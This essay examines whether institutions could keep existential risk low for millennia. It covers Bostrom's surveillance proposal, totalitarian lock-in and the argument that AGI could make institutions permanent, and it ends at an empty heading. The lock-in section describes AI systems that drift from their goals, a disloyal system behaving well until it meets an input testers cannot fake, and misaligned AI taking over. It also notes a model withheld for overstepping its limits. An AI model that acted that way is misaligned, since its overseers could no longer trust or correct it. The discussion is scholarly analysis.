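In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no technology can be uninvented. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or collect all the materials, and some people would use the bomb.

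Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade, so it includes disasters far short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

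The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that technologies that are more powerful for good purposes are usually more powerful for harmful ones too, so continued progress should eventually let one person destroy everything cheaply. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The trend towards cheaper destruction has been mixed so far. Nuclear weapons are still very hard to make 81 years after their invention, but some biological techniques have become much cheaper.

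If the hypothesis is true, lesser measures would help only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk from easy weapons by perhaps 5–10%, because nobody knows how destructive the weapon would be. One attacker might be able to kill a million people, a billion or everyone, and in the worst cases half as many attackers would still be far too many.

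He concludes that a general defence would require both policing good enough to catch anyone who starts to prepare an attack and global governance strong enough to stop states from attacking each other or refusing to police their own people. For the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which software monitors for suspicious activity. This would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Policing alone could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with a great deal of control over their populations.

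The policing would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction, which would be over 8,000 people today. If only ten people a year tried to use a weapon that could end humanity, there would be 100,000 attempts in ten thousand years. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, the police could miss no more than about one in 950,000.

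If no protective technology is possible, the world would need this policing for as long as people remembered how to make the weapon. It would then need a permanent government, but that need is not evidence that one is possible.

Bostrom also argues that the system may have to exist before anyone discovers the weapon, because governments might have only hours or days to respond. They could build it and leave it mostly unused, but he acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who took power to use.

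### Ord's stricter standard

Toby Ord's standard of existential security is stricter than protection from particular weapons. It requires total existential risk, including any that the government creates, to stay low for the rest of humanity's future.

A government with any fixed yearly chance of failing can't keep existential risk low indefinitely by itself, because over a long enough time it is almost certain to fail. Under the Lindy effect, the yearly chance of failure falls as *c*/*t*, where *t* is the government's age and *c* is a constant. The chance of survival then falls more slowly, but still towards zero. The chance of failure would have to shrink faster than *c*/*t*, or something other than the government would have to take over keeping the risk low.

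The risk of permanent tyranny would also count towards total existential risk. If a world government had a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of becoming permanently tyrannical, the chance over ten thousand years would be about 9.5%. For a 90% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, the total risk could be no more than 10%, and tyranny alone would account for nearly all of that.

### Caplan's totalitarian world state

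The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the danger of permanent tyranny is much larger. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he writes that totalitarian governments try to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century.

These regimes did not last long. In draft extracts he posted on Econlib, Caplan (2005) notes that Hitler's Reich fell in under 13 years, and that the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether such short lives were inherent or accidental, and argues that a totalitarian regime can outlast its founder only if later leaders share his aims. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may weaken their faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would not have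 this problem. Caplan therefore sees two main dangers: movement towards world government and any technology that makes succession easier.

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He repeats the estimate on Econlib (2008) and admits that it involves guesswork. If there is a one in five chance that such a state arises, it would need a one in four chance of lasting a thousand years, which means an annual hazard of about 1 in 720. That is less than half the rate at which Ciliberti's empires ended, and about a ninth of the rate for the full autocracies in Klimm's model. Having no rivals might reduce the hazard that much, but it would not stop the state from collapsing from within, as the largest simulated empires did.

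*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, gives Caplan's scenario lower priority than some other risks because it requires several unlikely steps. The regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. This is a good reason to think the probability is low, but 5% would still be very high for a catastrophe of this size.

Caplan also warns that exaggerated fears of disaster could be used to justify a world government that then turns totalitarian. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere else to move. Bostrom partly answers the worry about tyranny by suggesting that building a surveillance system carefully in calm times might reduce the risk, if a crisis would otherwise lead governments to build one in a hurry. His answer depends on the crisis being likely,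 whereas Caplan thinks most apparent emergencies turn out to be less serious than people believed.

Caplan and Bostrom agree that a government without rivals would be harder to replace. A bad world government might therefore last for the same reason as a good one.

### Three routes to lasting safety

Humanity could in principle stay safe through one institution that never fails, a chain of successors, or a one-time change that needs no upkeep.

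A singleton is the clearest hypothetical example of an institution that never fails. But nobody could test one in advance, and its risk of failing would have to be far lower than any past government's. Some writers expect AI enforcement to make such a low risk possible.

The Dutch water boards are a good example of a chain of institutions that pass on a task, since their many mergers never interrupted work on the dykes. A chain doesn't require any one institution to last, and it gives people chances to replace bad ones. But each time one institution replaces another, the task may be lost or left undone for a while.

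Sealing a nuclear-waste repository is a one-time change, because the sealed repository needs no upkeep. The eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared in 1980, is another, because the public no longer needs to be vaccinated against it. But laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep the virus, and in 2018 Canadian researchers described making horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered from a company. New technology can undo a one-time change or create a danger that the change did not cover.

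### Successions and gaps

If governments last 300 years on average, about the mean for Ciliberti's empires, there will be about 33 successions in ten thousand years. If each preserves the task with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do is *p*^33. For this to be 90%,

p = 0.9^(1/33) ≈ 0.997.

Each succession would therefore need a 99.7% chance of preserving the task. By the 3/N rule, showing that the chance was that high would take about 940 successions without a failure. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because fewer than half of the defunct international organisations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identified passed any of their work to another body, although some of that work was probably no longer needed.

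This calculation treats a lost task as lost forever. More often, somebody would resume it after a gap, and what matters is whether a catastrophe happens in the meantime. Suppose existential risk is 1 in 100,000 a year under a government and 1 in 1,000 a year in the gaps, which last 20 years each. (These figures are only illustrative, but 1 in 1,000 a year is milder than Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, which is about 1 in 550 a year.) A government and the gap after it take 320 years on average, so there are about 31 such cycles in ten thousand years, with 625 years of gaps and 9,375 years of government. The chance of surviving is

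e^(−(625/1,000 + 9,375/100,000)) = e^(−0.719) ≈ 49%.

The gaps take up about 6% of the time but supply 87% of the risk. The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Share of the risk from gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 49% | 87% |
| Gaps last 1 year | 88% | 25% |
| Gaps last 5 years | 77% | 63% |
| Gaps last 100 years | 8% | 97% |
| Risk in gaps is 1 in 10,000 a year | 86% | 40% |
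| Risk under government is 1 in 1 million a year | 53% | 99% |
| Governments last 1,000 years on average | 75% | 67% |

Making the governments ten times safer barely helps, because most of the risk comes when there is no government. Shortening the gaps between governments, or making those gaps less dangerous, helps much more. This could mean preparing a successor in advance, or storing dangerous materials where they would stay secure for a few years without staff. But to reach 90%, the gaps would have to average only about two months, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year under government already adds up to nearly 10%.

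Past gaps have been much longer than two months. In China, rival emperors competed for more than five of the imperial office's 21 centuries. If gaps took up the same share of ten thousand years, the chance of surviving would be about 9%. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since rival governments can each guard their own territory.

It is also hard to say how dangerous a gap in government would be. Governments often fall in wars, so a gap may come when people have the strongest reasons to use terrible weapons. But a collapse severe enough to end a world government might also close the laboratories and factories that make these weapons, leaving existing stockpiles as the main danger.

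### Rigid rules and new dangers

A government meant to keep existential risk low would need some rules that its leaders can't easily change, or the first ambitious leader could use its powers for other ends. But the people who write rigid rules can't anticipate every danger. A treaty written in 1950 to control all the weapons that then seemed able to destroy civilisation would probably have covered nuclear bombs and missed engineered viruses. The evidence on constitutions also favours flexibility, since those that are easier to amend tend to last longer.

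Giving the government a general power to ban any dangerous new technology would solve the problem of foresight. It would also give a tyrant an excuse to suppress printing presses, encryption or anything else that might help the opposition. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) reports Caplan's view that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously.

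Bostrom suggests using the strongest powers only against acts that a very large majority of people strongly oppose, and designing surveillance so that several independent parties must approve its use. The number of approvals required matters a lot. Suppose three independent bodies oversee a world government, and in a given century each has a 10% chance of falling under a tyrant's control and a 10% chance of wrongly blocking an urgent safety measure.

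| Approvals required | Chance that a tyrant controls enough bodies | Chance that an urgent measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

These figures are also illustrative, and real bodies would not be fully independent, because the same party or ideology could capture all of them. Even so, the table suggests using different rules for different decisions. Emergency measures could need approval from one body but expire within months, while permanent new powers could need approval from all three. The expiry would have to work every time, including when leaders wanted to prolong the emergency.

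### Safety without a lasting government

Existential risk might fall without a permanent government if protective technology improved faster than destructive technology. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous research and speeding up protective work, such as monitoring disease outbreaks and improving air filters. If cheap filters and sensors made every building safe from airborne diseases, a new pathogen would be much less dangerous whoever was in power.

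Space settlement could also reduce existential risk, since distant settlements might survive a catastrophe on Earth. These settlements might also be stable without a central government. Forethought suggests that defending a star system could be so much easier than conquering one that each group would keep its own indefinitely.

Bostrom argues that giving protective technology a head start only delays the danger if destruction remains easier in the long run. He thinks nuclear weapons may be an example, since there may never be an affordable way to stop a nuclear explosion from doing unacceptable damage. Space settlement could bring arms races back on a larger scale, because an Earth government would no longer be a singleton if independent colonies were within reach. Settlements far enough apart to be safe from each other's weapons would avoid this, but spreading that far could take a very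 long time. Thorstad doubts that any of the usual mechanisms, including space settlement, would bring risk down far enough and keep it there.

If protective technology eventually arrives, governments would have a much easier task. With the same inputs as the starting case above, including the 20-year gaps, humanity would have about a 96% chance of surviving 500 years, compared with about 61% if the risk stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year. Governments no more durable than past empires could therefore greatly improve humanity's chance of survival while people developed something better, provided that none became a tyranny that nobody could remove.

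## The argument that advanced AI could make institutions permanent

No track record could show that an institution has a 90% chance of lasting ten thousand years, so anyone who expects one to last that long needs another reason. The most detailed case so far is in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build institutions that pursue a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This would be an extreme form of *lock-in*, in which some feature of the world is very likely to persist for an extremely long time.

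### What the argument claims

The argument has three steps. People could use AGI to store a detailed account of their goals without losing any of it. They could then build AI systems that pursue those goals competently and faithfully until something external stops them or the goals require them to stop. Finally, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

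Finnveden and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, though it need not be more intelligent than people. They also assume that its builders have had enough time and money to design for stability, so lock-in might not be possible as soon as AGI exists. The last step of their argument assumes an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance, like Bostrom's singleton, and whose goals include keeping it.

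Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is possible, not that anyone will build one. Perhaps hardly anyone would want an institution whose goals they could not later change, or perhaps most people would come to similar views if they thought for long enough. Nor do they claim that extreme stability would take special effort, since it might come about by default if people stopped ageing, ran out of major technologies to invent and could easily give AI systems any goal.

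They consider the steps about storing goals and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain about faithful execution, because they can't identify and exclude every way an AI system's goals might drift. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, which it could do by giving up growth and invention altogether. Alien civilisations aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20%. These estimates concern whether such a society is possible, and are little guide to how likely any particular institution would be to survive.

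### Storing goals without errors

A written constitution can't settle cases its drafters never considered, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead. These could be digital copies of human brains, or AI systems that had spent a long time learning from the founders what they meant. Later officials could ask a stored mind how to apply a rule to a new technology.

Radiation or faulty hardware occasionally flips a bit of stored data from 0 to 1 or back. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy of a bit has a small chance *p* of flipping between comparisons, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 3*p*² with three copies and 10*p*³ with five.

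For example, suppose a stored mind takes up a petabyte (8 × 10^15 bits), each bit has a 1 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, and the copies are compared daily.

| Copies | Expected errors in 10,000 years | Expected errors in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 290 billion | about 29 trillion |
| 3 | about 9 | about 880 |
| 5 | about 3 in 10 billion | about 3 in 100 million |

More efficient codes can achieve the same reliability with less storage. A similar method protects calculations. Several machines do each part, and the next part uses the most common answer. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the extra hardware this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

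Frequent comparison matters as much as the number of copies. If the five copies were compared only once a century, there would be about a 32% chance of at least one error in ten thousand years. Comparing them often would require electricity, new hardware and working software for the whole period. In the terms of the nuclear-waste debate, the archive would depend on rolling stewardship by machines and would not be passively safe.

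The calculation also assumes that errors in different copies are independent. This is reasonable for stray radiation, but not for an earthquake that destroys a whole data centre. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose spreading copies around the world and replacing any that are lost. If each of five sites had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed on any given day, and a lost copy took a day to replace, the chance of ever losing all five at once over ten thousand years would be about 1 in 270 million.

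But some dangers could affect every site. The copies might share a software fault, the program that compares them might be faulty, or an insider might have access to all of them. A shared danger that struck once in 95,000 years on average would give a 10% chance of failure over ten thousand years, however many copies there were. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a global catastrophe or deliberate action could still destroy the institution, and name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need. Even if error correction makes the danger from random decay negligible, the total hazard could still be high.

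### Carrying out the goals

An AI system that remembers its founders' goals perfectly might still not pursue them. Making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend is called the *alignment problem*, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version. The systems would need only human-level ability, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid faster rivals. Their goals could also differ slightly from the founders'. A system enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could judge some borderline cases differently than the founders would, as long as it stopped every serious violation and rarely interfered with anything else.

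An AI system that starts with the right goals might lose them as it learns. If AI systems store their values as people seem to, as a mix of habits and intuitions, new experience could change those values. Finnveden and colleagues propose often resetting working systems to a tested state and having other systems supervise those that need longer memories. For important decisions, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system, describe the situation to them in different ways and let them discuss it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

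A majority vote among several systems could remove random drift, but only if the systems make different mistakes. If five systems each misjudge 1% of cases independently, the majority is wrong in about 1 in 100,000. But if 1 in 1,000 cases misleads all of them in the same way, the majority is wrong at least that often, however many systems vote. Copies of one original would probably share many blind spots.

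Testing has a similar limit, because a disloyal system could behave well until it saw something its testers could not fake, such as the factors of an extremely large number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems closely whenever something so unusual appears, and reading their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution could develop AI transparent enough for this if it were willing to commit the resources. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any unwanted internal drift.

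### The past causes of instability

Finnveden and colleagues list four causes of instability in past governments and argue that AI could remove them. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete.

| Cause | How AI could remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | A world government would have no foreign rivals | Powers that refuse to join, breakaway space settlements, alien civilisations |
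| Ageing and death | AI systems don't age and can have copies; medicine might stop people ageing | Leaders who lose power or change their minds for other reasons |
| Technological and social change | A dominant institution could outmatch any group that a new technology favoured | Conflicts among the institution's own goals |
| Internal rebellion | Loyal AI systems would replace the soldiers and officials whose help a coup needs | A fault or hack that affects many AI systems at once |

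Ending foreign intervention requires uniting the world first, so it is more a condition of the argument than a benefit of AI. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a world government has been technically feasible only for a short time, so the fact that none has formed yet is weak evidence about whether one will. They also cite models in which humanity would probably not see an alien civilisation for billions of years.

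Ending ageing may do little to prolong dictators' rule. The researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. This fits the record of Chinese emperors, whose reigns ended at the same rate whatever their age. Caplan attributes much of the change in communist regimes to succession, so immortality might do more to preserve an ideology than to keep one person in office.

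Technology has changed people's values as well as who holds power. The printing press, for instance, helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect this kind of disruption to end once people have invented every major technology, and to matter less before then if one group is already dominant. But an institution that aims to keep power, obey its citizens and leave their beliefs alone would have to give up one of those aims if a new technology led citizens to want a different government.

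The argument that rebellion could be prevented is the strongest of the four, because a coup usually needs help from soldiers or police. Rebels might still act without such help, so the institution would also have to watch the population. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power cost about $10 an hour. At that price, having a human-level AI watch each person around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and even at the slower rate the annual cost would fall to about $20 trillion after two decades. Finnveden and colleagues also think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

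These remaining dangers matter because the institution would have to last so long. Suppose each of the four causes accounted for a quarter of the rate at which Ciliberti's empires ended, and AI eliminated three of them and halved the fourth. The rate would fall from 1 in 298 a year to about 1 in 2,400. An institution would then have a 66% chance of lasting a thousand years, but only a 1.5% chance of lasting ten thousand. For a 90% chance of lasting ten thousand years, AI would have to cut the original rate by 99.7%, and for the same chance of lasting a million years, by 99.997%.

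An AI institution might also outlast the people it was meant to protect. Finnveden and colleagues point out that biological pandemics could not spread to AI systems, and that nuclear power or stored energy could keep them running if dust blocked the sun for years. If a pandemic killed everyone and the AI systems kept enforcing the constitution, the institution would have survived but failed to protect anyone.

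### Immortal rulers, designed citizens and binding treaties

MacAskill accepts this argument and adds other ways values could persist. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, army and police with copies of himself. Rulers could also design AI citizens, and perhaps their own descendants, to support them, so a dictatorship might not need surveillance. Even without a dictator, people could alter their own minds so that no evidence would change a religious or political belief.

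Two of MacAskill's mechanisms don't require a world government. One is *defence-dominance*, where holding territory is much easier than taking it. If this lasted until people had invented every major weapon, the division of power at that time could become permanent. MacAskill concedes that past periods of defence-dominance were temporary, since new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches.

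The other is a treaty that AI enforces. Two countries could agree that all their military and police AI would obey the treaty, and each could check the other's systems. Most of the failed arms-control agreements ended when a government left, and an AI-enforced treaty, if it worked, would make leaving difficult. But Coe and Vaynman found that inspections can help an enemy plan an attack, and a country that let a rival examine its military AI in detail might show the rival how to defeat it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also notes that such agreements could persist even if both sides came to regret them. Countries could also make irrevocable threats to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, which might deter a war or make one much worse.

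A government could make its power permanent in stages, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". It might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Ten such stages, each twice as long as the last, would cover just over ten thousand years. If the government had a 99% chance of success at each stage, it would have about a 90% chance of completing all ten. If it had a 90% chance at each stage, it would have about a 35% chance of completing them.

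This is a strong form of the Lindy effect. In the power-law formula, *c* would be about 0.015 if each stage had a 99% chance of success and 0.15 if the chance were 90%, far below the values of 1 and 2 used earlier. Even then, the government would eventually fail unless each stage was safer than the last. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved at each stage, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. However, past governments also used their power to entrench themselves, and statistical studies have not found hazards that fall nearly this fast.

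MacAskill is "not confident" that events with such lasting effects will occur, but thinks some are reasonably likely within the lifetimes of people alive today. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, settling much of what is now undecided about how good the future will be. He expects most of this reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, and he doesn't derive it from a model.

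### Preserved words and mistaken goals

A rule can lose its meaning as the world changes, even if its wording is perfectly preserved. Hurrem's instructions for her soup kitchen survived for centuries, while rich families drew money from the kitchen. Similarly, it could be unclear whether a rule against "weapons of mass destruction" covered an invention that could either cure diseases or spread them.

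Storing minds addresses this better than storing text, but a mind from the founding era would first have to learn about the later world, and its answer might depend on who explained that world and how. Consulting several copies with different briefings would help, though the institution would still have to decide what to do when they disagreed. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could keep troubling questions away from its AI systems, or even halt philosophy and technological progress. That might preserve some religions or constitutions, but it would be a poor choice for an institution meant to keep existential risk low, because that institution would have to investigate strange new dangers.

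*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that present AI systems have only "acquired preferences", because they don't produce their own components and natural selection has not shaped them to survive. Outside interactions with users, it argues, they therefore lack what makes the values of living things persist. This is a more basic reason to doubt that current systems would guard a constitution by themselves. The argument is weaker against systems that engineers build and test for that purpose, because the institution needs them to behave reliably and may not need them to care about anything as animals do.

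The first system might also start with the wrong goals. Its builders could misunderstand what they want, describe it badly or train a system that only appears to share their goals. Error correction would then preserve the wrong goals just as well as the right ones. Comparing later systems with the original would not reveal the problem, because the original would have the same wrong goals.

Finnveden and colleagues rely on the institution having enough time for extensive testing before anyone hands over power. They acknowledge that there may be no time left if people deploy AGI widely before solving alignment. In that case, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to take over the world, so ordinary human governments may not continue even if lock-in fails. This is a reason to doubt that history will continue as before, but it doesn't make the founders' goals any more likely to survive.

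### Rivals, competition and decay

If several powers were run by AI, each could be stable internally until another destroyed it. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a dominant institution, and they consider agreement between powers a larger obstacle than cost. They suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. MacAskill thinks AI-driven growth could turn a small lead into overwhelming power, so one country or alliance may well become dominant even without an agreement. If rivals don't reach an agreement and no power becomes dominant, the argument that institutions could last millions of years loses one of its main premises, although some countries might last a long time behind strong defences.

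Competition could change values even without war. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson separates two processes that he thinks MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* mixes together. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and prevent any deviation, or competition might continue until the "fittest" values became the most common. Values would stop changing in both cases, but under competition nobody would have chosen them. A country that kept its founders' goals could lose to one that let its goals change to suit circumstances. Finnveden and colleagues reply that this would matter less with aligned AI, because a system could pursue power just as effectively whatever its final goals. This reply is weaker if the goals forbid useful methods, such as threatening civilians.

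An institution with no competitors might decay instead. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that people almost always eventually discard large software systems and write new ones from scratch. Legal systems also grow more complex and harder to change, though reformers sometimes simplify them, as Emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Hanson adds that older firms tend to grow more slowly, although their chance of disappearing does not seem to depend on age. So decay might make a world government less effective without ending it, and no rival would be ready to replace it.

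Resetting AI systems to an earlier version would prevent some of this, but the laws, records and machinery around them would still accumulate. A rewrite from scratch would give the goals another chance to change.

MacAskill's book also claims that, historically, values have often been flexible early on and rigid later. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, disputes both this and his claim that society is relatively flexible now. The dispute affects how much weight historical analogies deserve. The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* depends mainly on what future technology could do, so it could be right even if history has no such pattern.

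### A hazard rate that nobody can estimate

Finnveden and colleagues don't estimate the institution's annual hazard, and nobody could estimate it from experience. No AGI-based institution has existed for even one year, so the 3/N rule can't set any useful limit. Simulated tests could provide some evidence before anyone built one. But as Butler and Finelli found for aircraft software, testing can't establish extremely low failure rates in a reasonable time. A simulation would also leave out any danger its designers hadn't imagined.

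The argument's defenders can fairly answer that engineers often have good reasons to trust a design before it has a long record. For example, calculating how well five copies of a file would protect it from stray radiation didn't require a million years of data. But that calculation covers one well-understood danger, and the institution's overall chance of surviving can't be much higher than the chance that its designers were right about all the other dangers.

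Suppose there is a 70% chance that the design works as intended, with a hazard of 1 in a million per year, and a 30% chance that it has a hidden flaw and fails as often as Ciliberti's empires did. Its chance of lasting ten thousand years is then about 69%, and making the working version even more reliable would add at most one percentage point. A 90% chance would therefore require much more confidence in the design than Finnveden and colleagues' "more likely than not" for eliminating drift. The designers would know more by the time they built it, and an institution that became more secure in stages could fix some flaws before they were fatal.

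### Whether permanence would be desirable

Even if a permanent institution is possible, it might be a bad idea. An institution that could keep existential risk low for millions of years could probably also keep a serious mistake in place for just as long, which could itself be an existential catastrophe.

Moral views have changed a great deal within a few generations. James Madison owned slaves, and the constitution he helped to write protected slavery, so machines that enforced it exactly as he understood it would have protected slavery too. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes how values built into governing AI systems in 2026 could become "petrified" while human morality continued to change. MacAskill worries that moral progress may partly depend on new generations growing up with different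 views, which would stop if people designed the next generation's values. He also expects people who become dictators to be more sadistic and ruthless than average.

There are also arguments for making some institutions permanent. MacAskill points out that it might seem reckless to leave the world open to a future fascist takeover, and Finnveden and colleagues say that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone else from locking in bad values. People might also want to guarantee basic human rights, or permanently prevent the use of weapons that could end civilisation.

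The longer humanity needs protection, the more risk of a permanent mistake is worth taking. In the earlier example of successive governments with 20-year gaps between them, humanity had a 49% chance of surviving ten thousand years. A permanent institution that prevented every other catastrophe would improve on those odds if its chance of locking in a catastrophic mistake was below 51%. But under the same successive governments, humanity had a 96% chance of surviving 500 years. If technology removed the danger by then, the permanent institution would be better only if its chance of such a mistake was below 4%.

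### Limited and revisable lock-in

A founder might avoid some of these dangers by locking in less. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. AI systems would stop a general from seizing power or a president from cancelling an election, but would obey the result of a fair vote, so people could still change policies.

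The institution could also cover only a few subjects. AI systems might enforce a ban on certain weapons and leave taxes, religion and most laws to ordinary governments. This would reduce the harm from mistaken rules, though a system strong enough to enforce the ban everywhere might be strong enough to do much more. MacAskill warns that a world that began by committing only to minimal moral norms could still drift into a much more thorough lock-in.

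Stability could increase slowly as people became surer of what they wanted. Finnveden and colleagues describe a society that first makes itself secure for a few decades, then for a few centuries, while it continues to discuss its values. If everyone took part, this would resemble Ord's proposal that humanity first achieve existential security and then reflect at length on what to do with the future. The same process could also help a small ruling group entrench itself if that group excluded everyone else.

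AI-enforced treaties need not last forever either. MacAskill mentions ones that are not indefinite, which could expire after, say, 50 years unless both sides renewed them. As with Jefferson's 19-year laws, each renewal date would then add to the risk of losing a vital rule.

A rule could instead stay in force until two large majorities voted to repeal it, one generation apart. Suppose each 25-year generation independently has a 1% chance of producing a large majority for repealing a ban on a deadly technology. The ban would have a 98% chance of being repealed within ten thousand years if one vote were enough, but only about a 4% chance if repeal required such votes in two consecutive generations.

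Real generations influence each other, so the second vote would mainly protect against temporary changes in opinion. If people turned against the ban permanently, they could still remove it. That is useful if the founders were wrong to ban the technology, but if the technology could kill everyone, removing the ban could allow that to happen.

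## How AI rules and AI systems have held up so far

The kind of permanent institution Finnveden and colleagues describe would need rules that stay in force and AI systems that keep to the goals and limits people set. The evidence on each covers about three years. Governments and companies have changed several of their main rules within two and a half years. AI systems have become better at keeping to assigned goals, but in September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model partly because it overstepped its limits.

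### Four commitments since 2023

| Commitment | Start | Change | Time before the change | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | 448 days | Weakening, with a partial replacement later |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | 19 September 2023 | Dropped 24 February 2026 | 889 days | Weakening, partly replaced by reporting duties |
| EU start date for stand-alone high-risk systems | 1 August 2024 | Postponed 27 July 2026 | 725 days | Weakening, partly a correction |
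| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | None by 1 December 2026 | 63 days so far | None |

President Biden's order required companies training the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records that President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. He used the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders at once and opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy. The rule therefore ended mainly because of an election, as several arms-control treaties did.

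The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced just after Biden's order, continued under a new name and still tested some models by agreement with their developers. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If that scheme counts as a partial successor, the succession gap was about 17 months.

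Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and Firstpost reported that the company cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for external review, which the company presents as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

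The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitment. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* argues that the original pledge was clearly unconditional, so making it depend on competitors was a massive change. Anthropic had said from the start that it would update the policy, but a promise to pause offers little protection if the company can remove it when pausing becomes expensive.

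Anthropic had issued eight versions of the policy by May 2026. A data set of formal lifetimes would show one continuous policy since 2023 and would not record that it had lost its strictest promise. Other parts of the policy may last longer because lawmakers have copied them. GovAI notes that such company policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

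The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Developers and users of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education and law enforcement, were due to comply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the consultancy SAIG.

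The European Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The change therefore partly corrects an unrealistic timetable, but it leaves people without the protections for another 16 months. The same amendment also banned additional practices, according to the law firm Cooley. The delay has little bearing on existential risk because, according to SAIG, it does not change the separate duties for general-purpose models.

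### The White House accord

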